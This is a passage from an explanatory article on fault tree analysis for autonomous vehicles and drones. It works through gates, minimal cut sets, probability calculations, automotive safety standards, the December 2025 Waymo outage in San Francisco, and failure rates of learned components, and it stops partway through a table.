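# Fault tree analysis of top-level safety requirements in autonomous systems

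## What is a fault tree, and what does it have to do with a top-level safety requirement?

Fault tree analysis is a safety engineering method for working out how a system could reach one particular serious failure. An analyst writes the failure at the top of a page, lists its possible direct causes underneath, and then does the same for each cause. The analyst stops at events that don't need to be broken down further, such as a relay that sticks or a mechanic who leaves a valve shut. Symbols between the levels show whether one cause is enough or several must occur together. The finished diagram represents a logical expression, so engineers can simplify it with algebra and, if they know how likely the events at the bottom are, calculate the probability of the failure at the top.

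In a fault tree for a car, aircraft, drone or spacecraft that steers itself, the failure at the top, called the *top event*, is often the violation of a top-level safety requirement. Engineers place such a requirement on the behaviour of the whole system to avoid a hazard. For example, if the requirement is "the vehicle shall not hit a pedestrian", the top event is the vehicle hitting a pedestrian. The causes below it may have no obvious connection to safety equipment.

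H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1962, under a US Air Force contract, to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman I intercontinental ballistic missile. The Minuteman analysts drew only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), those three gave a complete overview of a complicated system. Boeing began using fault trees in civil aircraft design around 1966. In 1970 the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote failure probability criteria into its rules for transport aircraft, and the method spread through civil aviation.

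NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986, because a calculation early in the Apollo project had given such a low probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began sponsoring a course on system safety in 1975, and more than 200 of its staff and contractors attended. The course material became the *Fault Tree Handbook* (NUREG-0492) by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, published in 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. It remains the usual starting point for the technique.

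### From a hazard to a top event

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the car industry, the search for hazards follows ISO 26262, a series of international standards on the safety of vehicle electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets the requirements for this first step, called hazard analysis and risk assessment. Analysts go through the vehicle's functions and ask how each could malfunction. Automatic braking, for instance, could activate too late, or for no reason on a motorway. For each malfunction in each driving situation, they then estimate how badly it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in that situation, and how well the people involved could still prevent the harm.

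Those estimates determine an *integrity level*, a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. In ISO 26262 the grade is the ASIL (automotive safety integrity level), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. Late braking for a pedestrian on a city street would be rated at or near D because the injuries can be fatal, the situation arises daily, and the pedestrian can do little about it. The level does not measure how often the function actually fails.

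The analysts next write a requirement that, if met, avoids the hazard or reduces its risk to an acceptable level. ISO 26262 calls this top-level safety requirement a *safety goal*. In EAST-ADL, a modelling language for vehicle electronics, every safety goal has an ASIL, and a goal that merges several similar ones takes the highest ASIL among them (*SafetyRequirement::SafetyGoal*).

The analyst gets the top event by negating the requirement, which takes some care. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise writing down the criteria for success first and then defining the top event as the failure to meet them. In their example, a cooling system succeeds if two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours. The top event is therefore that two pumps fail to start or fail to keep running, which is more specific than "cooling fails".

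The pedestrian requirement needs the same treatment. Suppose it applies only within the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, and those conditions exclude snow. A tree for "the vehicle hits a pedestrian within its operational design domain" then has no branch for a car that keeps driving itself after snow starts to fall. The analyst has to decide whether the requirement should cover that case before drawing any gates.

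Each event in a fault tree must also either happen or not. "The car stopped rather close to the pedestrian" can't be used as an event until someone sets a threshold distance.

Different requirements on the same mission give different trees. For an uncrewed mission that brings samples back from Mars, one top event might be loss of containment of the sample and another might be failure of the mission. A probe that never leaves the Martian surface fails the mission without releasing anything on Earth. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts get the top event wrong "a surprising number of times", often because they never checked it with the person who will use the result to make a decision. Every branch of the tree then describes causes of the wrong event.

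### Gates, basic events and minimal cut sets

Below the top event, the analyst works down in small steps, from each event to its immediate causes. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water reaches it. A burst water main may be the origin, but it belongs several levels further down. Similarly, the immediate cause of a car hitting a pedestrian is that the car neither slowed nor steered away in time. An error in its map may appear at a lower level. An analyst who jumps straight to the suspected cause skips the levels where other causes would have appeared.

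*Gates* connect each event to the causes below it. With an OR gate, the upper event occurs if at least one of the lower events occurs. For example, a valve may be closed because its hardware failed, because someone closed it for a test, or because of human error. With an AND gate, the upper event occurs only if all the lower events occur. A spacecraft that draws power from two fuel cells and a battery loses all power only if all three fail.

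With a k-out-of-n gate, which NASA's handbook calls a combination gate, the upper event occurs if at least k of the n lower events occur. Three flight computers that vote on each command lose their majority when two of them fail, so the gate is 2-out-of-3. Engineers usually state how many units must *work*, which makes it easy to use the wrong k. A system that needs m of its n units to work fails once n − m + 1 of them have failed, so a system that needs three of four fails at the second failure.

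Other gates are special cases of AND and OR. In an INHIBIT gate, a single cause produces the output event only under a stated condition, as when a rubber seal fails only below the temperature at which it stiffens. A PRIORITY AND gate requires its inputs to occur in a particular order.

The tree ends in *basic events*, which the analyst chooses not to break down further. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a telephone. An analysis could stop at the handset, its screws or, in principle, its atoms, and the right depth depends on what has gone wrong. They also note that the system's outer boundary could be the wall socket or the national network. The outer boundary determines how comprehensive the analysis is, and the stopping depth determines how detailed it is. In practice, analysts stop where they have failure data, but they go deeper when they cannot show that two events are independent,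 for example because two devices draw on the same power supply.

A small tree shows how the pieces fit. Take a test car that drives itself while a safety operator sits at the wheel, ready to brake:

```
Car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path
└─ AND
   ├─ A: safety operator does not brake in time
   └─ car issues no braking command
      └─ OR
         ├─ B: detector misses the pedestrian
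         └─ C: braking computer has stopped
```

A *cut set* is any set of basic events that together bring about the top event. A *minimal cut set* is one from which nothing can drop out: take away any member and the remaining events no longer suffice. Boolean algebra finds them. If a multiplication sign stands for AND and a plus sign for OR, the tree reads

T = A · (B + C) = A · B + A · C

and the two terms on the right are the two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {A, C}. The set {A, B, C} would also produce the top event, but it is not minimal, since either B or C is superfluous.

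Much of a fault tree's value comes from this list, even before any probabilities are added. Designers look first for minimal cut sets with one member, because that single event can cause the top event alone. The example has none. A set made up of several identical parts is also a warning, because one manufacturing defect could disable them all at once. The same algebra run in reverse gives the smallest sets of events whose prevention guarantees that the top event cannot happen through anything in the tree. In the example these are {A} and {B, C}, so it is enough that the operator always brakes in time, or that the detector and the computer both always work.

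### Putting probabilities on the tree

If the basic events are independent, so that the occurrence of one does not alter the probability of another, two formulas cover most trees. For events with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

- AND gate: p₁ · p₂
- OR gate: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The second formula comes from the probability that neither lower event occurs, since only then does the upper event not occur. That probability is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one occurs, which is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂.

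For illustration, we can assume that each time a pedestrian is in the car's path, there is a 0.01 probability that the operator brakes too late, a 0.02 probability that the detector misses the pedestrian, and a 0.03 probability that the computer has stopped. The OR gate gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.0494, the probability that the car issues no braking command. The AND gate multiplies this by 0.01, so the top event has a probability of 0.000494, or about one in 2,000 encounters.

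Analysts often approximate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. Here the sum is 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0005. This is slightly too high because it double-counts the case in which all three events occur, but the error is conservative and hardly matters when the probabilities are small. The calculation also shows which design improvements would help most. Halving the operator's probability halves the result, whereas a computer that never stopped would still leave 0.0002. More formal importance measures rank the events in a large tree in a similar way.

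If the three inputs of a 2-out-of-3 gate each have probability p, exactly two can occur in three ways and all three in one way, so the output probability is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. At p = 0.01 this is 0.000298, roughly a thirtieth of the probability that a single unit fails.

Failure data for hardware usually come as rates per hour. If a part fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. A part that fails once per 100,000 hours on average has about a 0.0001 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight.

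All of these figures are valid only if the events are independent. In the example, low sun that dazzles the camera may well dazzle the operator too, in which case 0.01 × 0.02 understates the probability of the first cut set. If an event appears in several branches of the same tree, those branches are not independent either, so we can't calculate each one separately and combine the answers.

### Working from the bottom up

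Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components and the ways each can fail, then traces each failure mode forward to its effect on the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate it with two amplifiers in parallel, each of which fails with a probability of 0.001. In 90% of failures the amplifier goes open-circuit, which is harmless as long as the other one works. In 5% it short-circuits and takes down the whole system. The remaining 5% are other modes, which the analysts count as equally bad to be cautious. Adding the critical entries for both amplifiers gives a probability of 0.0002 that a single failure brings down the system. If they had assumed that any amplifier failure was fatal, they would have got 0.002.

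The table has no row for both amplifiers going open-circuit, because a standard FMEA covers only one failure at a time. A fault tree for "no output signal" would include both failures under an AND gate. On these figures the omission is trivial, since the pair has a probability of less than one in a million. It matters far more in a system whose designers have already removed every critical single failure, where only combinations of failures remain.

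But FMEA can find kinds of accident that a fault tree misses, because a fault tree contains only causes of its top event, and only those the analyst thinks realistic. Someone who starts from a cracked camera lens and follows its consequences may reach a kind of accident that nobody had listed as a top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore recommend working in both directions to get a complete set of accident sequences. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from unsafe control actions instead of failed parts.

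### Faults, performance insufficiencies and the two road-vehicle standards

In fault tree analysis, the term "fault" covers more than component failures. A relay that stays open when it receives a voltage has failed. But if it closes at the wrong time because something upstream sent it a voltage too early or too late, Stamatelatos and colleagues call this a fault but not a failure, since the relay worked as designed. Their other example is a drawbridge that rises under traffic because the attendant gave the command too early. A fault tree can include these events as well as human and software errors.

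Car makers use the word more narrowly. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, whether from random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, or from systematic ones, such as a programming error present in every car of a series. The standard is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. That is mostly reasonable for an airbag controller but not for a car that has to recognise pedestrians, because a camera and its software can miss a person in dark clothing at dusk without malfunctioning.

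The companion standard for that case is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers systems that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings, from driver assistance to full automation. It leaves faults to ISO 26262 and addresses hazards that arise because the specification has a gap, such as an unusual road sign that nobody thought to include, or because the technology has limits. ISO (2022) calls such a limit a *performance insufficiency*, defined as a limitation of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a *triggering condition* activates it. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the system's poor accuracy is the insufficiency.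 A fault tree is made of events, so the analyst enters the wrong output, which is the system's report of a vehicle where there is only a sign.

ISO divides the causes of hazardous events among several standards, in part as follows:

| Cause | Standard |
|---|---|
| Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Gaps in the specification and performance insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms | ISO 21448 |
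| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver or other road users | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attacks on security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The distinction between the first two rows is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but separates the two because their remedies differ. Engineers can fix a programming error once they find it, whereas a detector's limits call for better sensors, a narrower operational design domain, or long testing to find the conditions that trigger them. ISO names machine learning as a technology for which the distinction is particularly important. A *learned component*, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from machine learning, together with the processing around it, can give wrong answers even if it has no defect that an inspector could identify.

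The test car's tree mixes these categories. The stopped computer (C) is a fault, the missed pedestrian (B) is a performance insufficiency, and the inattentive operator (A) is foreseeable misuse. An analyst who kept strictly to ISO 26262 could leave out B and arrive at a probability of 0.0003, which is correct for faults but underestimates the risk to pedestrians.

A *safety case* is a document that brings these analyses together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a robotaxi is acceptably safe on the streets of one city in dry weather. Narrower claims support it, such as the claim that no single fault can disable the brakes, and each of these needs evidence. A fault tree's list of minimal cut sets is evidence for a claim about single faults, while a claim about the detector would rest mainly on test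 results.

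## How does a fault tree trace a remote detail to a serious failure?

At every level of a fault tree, the causes listed under an event must be immediate, necessary and sufficient. The tap that gives no water illustrated the first condition. "Necessary" excludes anything that merely tends to accompany the event, and "sufficient" means that the listed causes must bring about the event without any unlisted cause.

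The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a drone has a route planner and a geofence, a separate function that stops the drone at the edge of a forbidden zone. A planned path across the zone puts the drone inside it only if the geofence also fails, so both events belong under an AND gate.

The 1981 handbook by Vesely and colleagues turns the rule into a procedure. At each event, the analyst first decides whether a fault in a single component could account for it. If so, the analyst draws an OR gate and looks for three kinds of cause:

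- a *primary fault*, in which the component fails under conditions that it should withstand
- a *secondary fault*, in which it fails because conditions exceed what its designers allowed for
- a *command fault*, in which it works properly but receives a wrong input or command

Command faults lead the analyst away from the obvious safety equipment. A working planner will route a drone through a restricted zone if the zone is missing from its map, so the analyst next has to explain why it is missing. The map came from a database that is updated by an overnight job, and the job may have stopped because a password expired. By tracing where each input came from, the analyst adds the update job to the tree even if nobody had labelled it as safety-related.

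The handbook also has a "no miracles" rule. If a component would pass a fault along by working normally, the analyst must assume that it works normally. The analyst can't leave out the stale map just because the planner might happen to choose another route.

An analyst has to stop tracing causes at some point. One who stops at "planner fails" and assigns it a failure rate from testing will not reach the database as a possible cause.

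### A drone with two barriers and one database

*Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) describes part of a fault tree for DroneResponse, a system of drones that fly themselves on search-and-rescue missions. US regulators close some airspace to drones, and a drone that strays into it could collide with an airliner, a military aircraft or a medical helicopter. One basic event in the tree is a drone using outdated data about restricted airspace.

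The example below takes that event and adds an invented system around it. The planner and the geofence both read the same airspace database.

```
Drone enters restricted airspace
└─ AND
   ├─ planned path crosses restricted airspace
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ P: planner fails
   │     └─ S: airspace database is stale
   └─ geofence does not stop the drone
      └─ OR
         ├─ G: geofence fails
         └─ S: airspace database is stale
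```

S means that the database lacks a restriction on this drone's route, since a database that is out of date about some other region does no harm on this flight. P means that the planner goes wrong even though the data are correct, and G means the same for the geofence.

In Boolean algebra, the tree reads:

T = (P + S) · (G + S)
= P · G + P · S + S · G + S · S

S · S is simply S, because "the database is stale and the database is stale" is the same condition as "the database is stale". The terms P · S and S · G then drop out, since S is enough by itself whether or not the planner or the geofence fails. What remains is

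T = S + P · G

so the minimal cut sets are {S} and {P, G}. The drone appears to have two barriers between it and the restricted zone, but the update job is a single point of failure behind both.

Suppose that on each flight P and G each have a probability of 10⁻³ and S has a probability of 10⁻⁴, and that the three are independent. Each branch under the AND gate then has a probability of 1 − (1 − 10⁻³)(1 − 10⁻⁴), or about 1.1 × 10⁻³. An analyst who multiplies the two branches gets 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly one flight in 830,000. But the branches are not independent, because S is in both. The correct calculation starts from the simplified expression:

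S + P · G − S · P · G = 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ − 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

That is about one flight in 9,900, more than 80 times the first figure. Both calculations used the correct gate formulas, but the first was wrong because it applied them before the algebra had removed a basic event that appears twice in the tree.

The simplified expression also shows which improvements are worth making. Making the planner fail a tenth as often reduces the total by less than 1%. Adding a third barrier that reads the same database helps little more, because the total can't fall below S. If the geofence had its own airspace data, the expression would no longer reduce to S, and the figure of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ would become correct. That requires two separate sources rather than two copies of one feed.

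A cheaper remedy is to block takeoff if the data are older than some limit. If this check misses one stale database in a hundred, the S term becomes 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ and the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The analyst then has to look at how the check could fail. For example, it would miss every stale database that an update job had stamped with today's date.

### Measuring how much an event matters

Reliability engineers use importance measures to rank the events in a large tree. The *Birnbaum importance* of an event is the probability of the top event if that event is certain to occur, minus the probability of the top event if that event cannot occur. For the stale database, the first probability is 1 and the second is P · G, or 10⁻⁶, so the Birnbaum importance is 0.999999. For the planner, the two probabilities are about 0.0011 and 0.0001, so the importance is about 0.001.

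The *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the top event's probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing the event. For the database it is

10⁻⁴ / (1.01 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.99

The planner and the geofence each score about 0.01. It is the same 1% both times, because they belong to the same cut set.

An event can score low on one measure and high on the other. If engineers make the update job so reliable that S falls to 10⁻⁸, the Fussell-Vesely importance of a stale database drops to about 0.01, so improving the job further would gain little. Its Birnbaum importance stays close to 1, because a stale database would still defeat both barriers. Someone who plans to replace the update job with a cheaper one needs to know the Birnbaum importance.

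Neither measure can rank an event that the analyst left out. If the tree stopped at "planner fails" and "geofence fails", each of those events would have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, and the engineers would spend money on the wrong parts.

### From the tree to requirements and tests

Negating a top-level safety requirement gives the top event of the fault tree, and negating a fault lower in the tree gives a more detailed requirement. If "the map is out of date" can contribute to a collision, then "the map shall be up to date" becomes a requirement. In *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, Schönemann, Winner and colleagues use this method to derive requirements for a car that parks itself. The driver gets out at the entrance of a car park, and the car finds its space with help from the building's management system and sensors.

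The study has nine safety goals. The one worked out in most detail is that the system shall prevent a collision between automated vehicles and persons, which has an ASIL of C. Below its violation is an OR gate with three branches, one each for failures in sensing, planning and acting. Each branch leads to a broad requirement and then to narrower ones, including these:

| Branch | Broad requirement | One of the narrower requirements |
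|---|---|---|
| Sense | Detect objects in the required area | Diagnose broken, covered or misplaced sensors |
| Plan | Do not plan a harmful trajectory | Plan routes on up-to-date, accessible, connected road segments |
| Act | Prevent unintended control actions | Detect corrupted or uncalibrated actuators |

A derived requirement inherits the integrity level of its safety goal. Keeping the road data current must therefore meet the same integrity level as building the pedestrian detector, although a list of the car's safety equipment would be unlikely to include map updates. Another safety goal, that the car must stay within the drivable area, leads to a requirement that the system detect whether it has received a digital map of the car park.

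Some of the requirements include numbers that a tester can check. To calculate the required sensor range, Schönemann and colleagues consider a self-parking car and a human-driven car that approach each other head-on at 30 km/h. The automated car travels 4.17 m before its brakes take hold, and the other car travels 14.17 m because its driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. Each car then travels another 4.34 m while braking at 8 m/s². With a margin of half a metre, the sensors need a range of about 27.5 m. A similar calculation, based on the widths of a parking space and an average car, gives a maximum error of 7.5 cm in the position of an object.

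The method suits only goals that follow the sense-plan-act pattern. This excludes the integrity of communication between the car and the building, a goal with the highest grade, ASIL D. The study claims that the method gives a more complete set of requirements than an unstructured search would, but it doesn't compare the two. It also leaves test cases to later work. *Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving* (Schönemann, 2019) sets out the full sequence, from safety goal to safety requirement to test case, as a reusable procedure.

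Fault trees can also be derived from existing requirements. In *Automated Fault Tree Generation from Requirement Structures*, Andersson (2015) generated them from a database of written requirements at the truck maker Scania. Each requirement holds only if certain assumptions hold. For example, turning the steering wheel must turn the truck, assuming there is enough hydraulic flow, and that flow has its own requirement, with further assumptions. These links show which requirements depend on which, but not how a particular failure spreads between them, so Andersson had to add that information. The generated trees for the steering and fuel gauge systems agreed with trees he drew by hand. Engineers can also use such a tree to check the requirements, because a missing assumption leaves a gap in the branches.

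A fuel gauge seems remote from safety too, until a driver trusts a wrong reading and the truck stops in a motorway lane.

Links between the tree and the requirements matter most when the design changes. DroneResponse requires a drone in autonomous mode to fetch restricted-airspace data from LAANC, the US system that provides such data to drone operators. An earlier design checked continuously during flight. A later one fetches the data once each time the drone plans a new path, which requires fewer requests. Both designs satisfy the requirement as worded, but if the authorities close an area after take-off, a drone with the later design may not receive the update until it next plans a path.

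To a programmer, this change looks like an optimisation that replaces one Java file with another. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore link the code to the requirement, the requirement to the basic event "stale data", and the root of the fault tree to the safety case that relies on it. They also link an event higher in the tree to an acceptance test. When the code changes, software flags everything connected to it, and the developer must record a reason. A safety analyst then decides whether the change matters. In the invented example, if continuous checks had kept S at 10⁻⁶ and the single fetch raised it to 10⁻⁴, the probability of entering restricted airspace would rise about fiftyfold. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang illustrate the approach on this one code change and don't measure whether it helps analysts make better decisions.

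Engineers can also use a fault tree to monitor a vehicle on the road. Conejo, Puig and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*, converted a fault tree for an automated Renault Mégane into software that checks for the tree's events as the car drives and can slow or stop it. They point out that a fault tree shows what could fail but not which safety measures are necessary, so they also needed the hazard analysis and a list of safe states. Their event probabilities, between 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻³, come from experiments under nominal conditions, so they may be too low for the bad weather and heavy traffic of the most dangerous scenario in their analysis.

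### Kinds of indirect path

An *indirect path* is a chain by which a part or process with no evident safety role contributes to the top event. The drone's database creates such a path through **shared data**. The path is hard to notice in operation because the functions that read the data give consistent results. The planner's route avoids every zone the geofence uses, so comparing the two reveals no conflict.

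**Support services** include electricity, cooling, clocks and communication links. Diagrams of a vehicle's functions often omit them because they don't detect or steer anything. But if the clock that timestamps a camera's images is off by a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h will miscalculate its distance from a stationary pedestrian by 1.4 m. The failure of a support service usually appears in the tree as a command fault in several branches. Two sensors can also fail together without sharing any part, for instance when fog obscures the view of both.

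Maintenance can introduce a fault into a vehicle that left the factory without one. If a garage replaces a windscreen and leaves the camera behind it one degree out of line, an object 30 m away appears about half a metre from its true position. The error exceeds the valet parking study's 7.5 cm tolerance at just over 4 m. A requirement to detect misplaced sensors therefore belongs in the tree, even though no sensor has failed.

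**Development tools** can leave errors in the system before the vehicle moves. A program that converts airspace maps into the drone's format might drop zones with very complicated outlines. A testing tool cannot create such an error, but it can fail to reveal one, so the analyst puts the tool's failure under an AND gate with the error it should have caught. Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, which covers both cases, developers assess whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce or miss an error and how likely they would be to notice.

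If the converter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping a certain zone, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that every drone in the fleet lacks the zone on every flight until someone fixes the converter. This is different from one flight in a thousand going wrong.

The last kind of path runs through the **human back-up**. Analysts like to put a person under an AND gate, as with the safety operator in the test car, because multiplying by a small probability of human failure lowers the probability of the whole branch. That is reasonable if the person is free to help when needed. An operator in the car watches only that car, but a remote assistant serves many cars, which can all need help at once if the same event affects them.

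### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city. Robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and the delayed responses contributed to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the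 number of disabled signals.

Later testimony fits this account. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the cars coped early in the outage but that requests for checks piled up as it continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo also said it has about 70 people on duty at any one time to assist its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, or about 36 per assistant. CBS News also reports that mobile data service failed and cars lost contact with their base, a cause missing from Waymo's own account.

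The following tree is a reconstruction from these public accounts, not an analysis by Waymo.

```
Car stands at a dark signal for more than two minutes
└─ AND
   ├─ car waits for remote confirmation
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ D: power cut darkens signals over a large area
   │     └─ R: software requires confirmation at dark signals
   └─ no answer arrives within two minutes
      └─ OR
         ├─ requests exceed what remote staff can handle
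         │  └─ AND
         │     ├─ D: power cut darkens signals over a large area
         │     ├─ R: software requires confirmation at dark signals
         │     └─ N: staffing is adequate only for smaller outages
         └─ L: car has lost its data link
```

D and R are repeated events, like the stale database. The tree simplifies to D · R · N + D · R · L, so its minimal cut sets are {D, R, N} and {D, R, L}. Waymo's account supports the first, and the second depends on the report of lost mobile service. The rule and the staffing level are standing conditions that someone chose, rather than failures in the ordinary sense, and they are harmless until the lights go out. An analyst who estimated the staff's response time from a normal week and multiplied it in as an independent back-up would have repeated the mistake in the first drone calculation.

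Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, came to a similar view without using a fault tree. He told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because the company could not help so many robotaxis at once.

The number of cars that stopped is less certain than some reports suggest. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is closer to a count of stops lasting at least two minutes, and one car could stop several times. After nearly all of those stops, the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve the car.

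Whether a stationary car counts as a serious failure depends on the top-level requirement. If the requirement is that the car shall not hit anyone, stopping is usually the safe response, and a tree for its violation may not include this branch. The branch belongs under a requirement such as "the fleet shall not obstruct emergency vehicles". Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 that evening, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, said stalled cars had also hindered emergency vehicles heading for the burning substation.

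The telephone line that emergency crews use to get a car moved was another human back-up, and it also failed. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent long periods on hold, once for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo has since changed the confirmation rule. Jain told supervisors that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This removes R from the reconstructed tree. Because R is in both minimal cut sets, removing it should help more than adding staff alone. The change also creates a new path to failure through shared data, because the cars now depend on an outage notice that has to be correct and has to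 reach them, possibly over a mobile network that has also lost power.

The notice also covers only one reason many cars might get stuck at the same time. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a park in the north of the city, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

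## How does a learned component enter the tree?

The tree for the test car gave its detector a 0.02 probability of missing a pedestrian. Engineers could estimate such a probability for a relay by running a thousand relays and counting how many fail. But a trained neural network doesn't wear out, and its numerical settings stay fixed after training, so it always gives the same answer for the same image. For any given image, the probability of a miss therefore seems to be either 0 or 1, not 0.02.

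Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, locates the randomness in the inputs. Nobody knows in advance which scenes a vehicle will meet. The failure probability of the network is the share of operational inputs on which it gives a wrong answer, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right.

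Suppose, for illustration, that the camera on a taxiing aircraft can see a warning sign in only four ways:

| View of the sign | Share of inputs | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.70 | right |
| Rain | 0.20 | right |
| Dusk | 0.07 | wrong |
| Low sun behind the sign | 0.03 | wrong |

The failure probability is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If the airline moves the aircraft to an airport where dusk views make up 0.12 of the inputs and daylight views 0.65, the probability rises to 0.15, even though the network is unchanged. A learned component's failure probability therefore means little without a description of the inputs, and it goes out of date when they change. For this reason, Pai includes input frequencies in the definition of the operational design domain.

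Pai proves that this quantity equals the network's *generalisation error*, which is the average score over all operational inputs when each wrong answer scores one and each right answer scores zero. Developers estimate generalisation error by running the network on test images not used in training, so an analyst can use ordinary test results to estimate a number at the bottom of a fault tree.

### A missing alert with all the equipment working

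Pai's example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. Further software decides from several images whether a sign is really there, and if so, a controller alerts the crew. Pai treats the network, its image preparation and the decision software as one learned component. The system can also apply the brakes, but the study covers only the alert.

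Pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs, and the alert backs them up if they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a failure of the alert as minor, for which US aviation guidance allows a probability of at most 10⁻³ per flight hour. The system and its failure budget come from an earlier study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), who allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then halved it, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and encounters two signs. The resulting limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

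Pai found an error in the earlier fault tree. Aviation assessments distinguish the loss of a function from its malfunction, and Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss. They counted only a false alert as a malfunction. But an alert can fail to appear while the braking system and the flight warning system are both working, simply because the network didn't recognise the sign. In simplified form, the corrected tree is:

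```
Restricted-area alert malfunctions
└─ OR
   ├─ alert appears although there is no sign
   └─ no alert appears although there is a sign
      └─ OR
         ├─ flight warning system malfunctions
         ├─ other hardware fails at random
         └─ learned component does not confirm the sign
```

The last event is a performance insufficiency. Pai departs from normal aviation practice by including it alongside the hardware failures, but follows that practice by leaving out errors in conventional software.

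Loss and malfunction have the same budget in this system, so the correction changes what engineers look for but not the numbers. An engineer who thinks a missing alert means lost equipment might add a self-test to detect a dead camera, but the camera would pass that test each time the network missed a sign.

### From one sign in 5,000 to one image in ten

The budget applies to whole signs, but developers test networks on single images. The decision software connects the two by confirming a sign if the network has detected it in at least six of twelve images, in any order.

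The number twelve comes from the time available. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.43 m/s (30 knots), the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft at up to 6 m/s², and the network has to detect a sign from at most 85 m away. The aircraft therefore needs about 66 m to stop, which leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to collect the images.

The component misses the sign if the network misses it in at least seven images. This is a 7-out-of-12 gate with one image under each input. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, then

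P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. Some values show how steeply the result rises:

| Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
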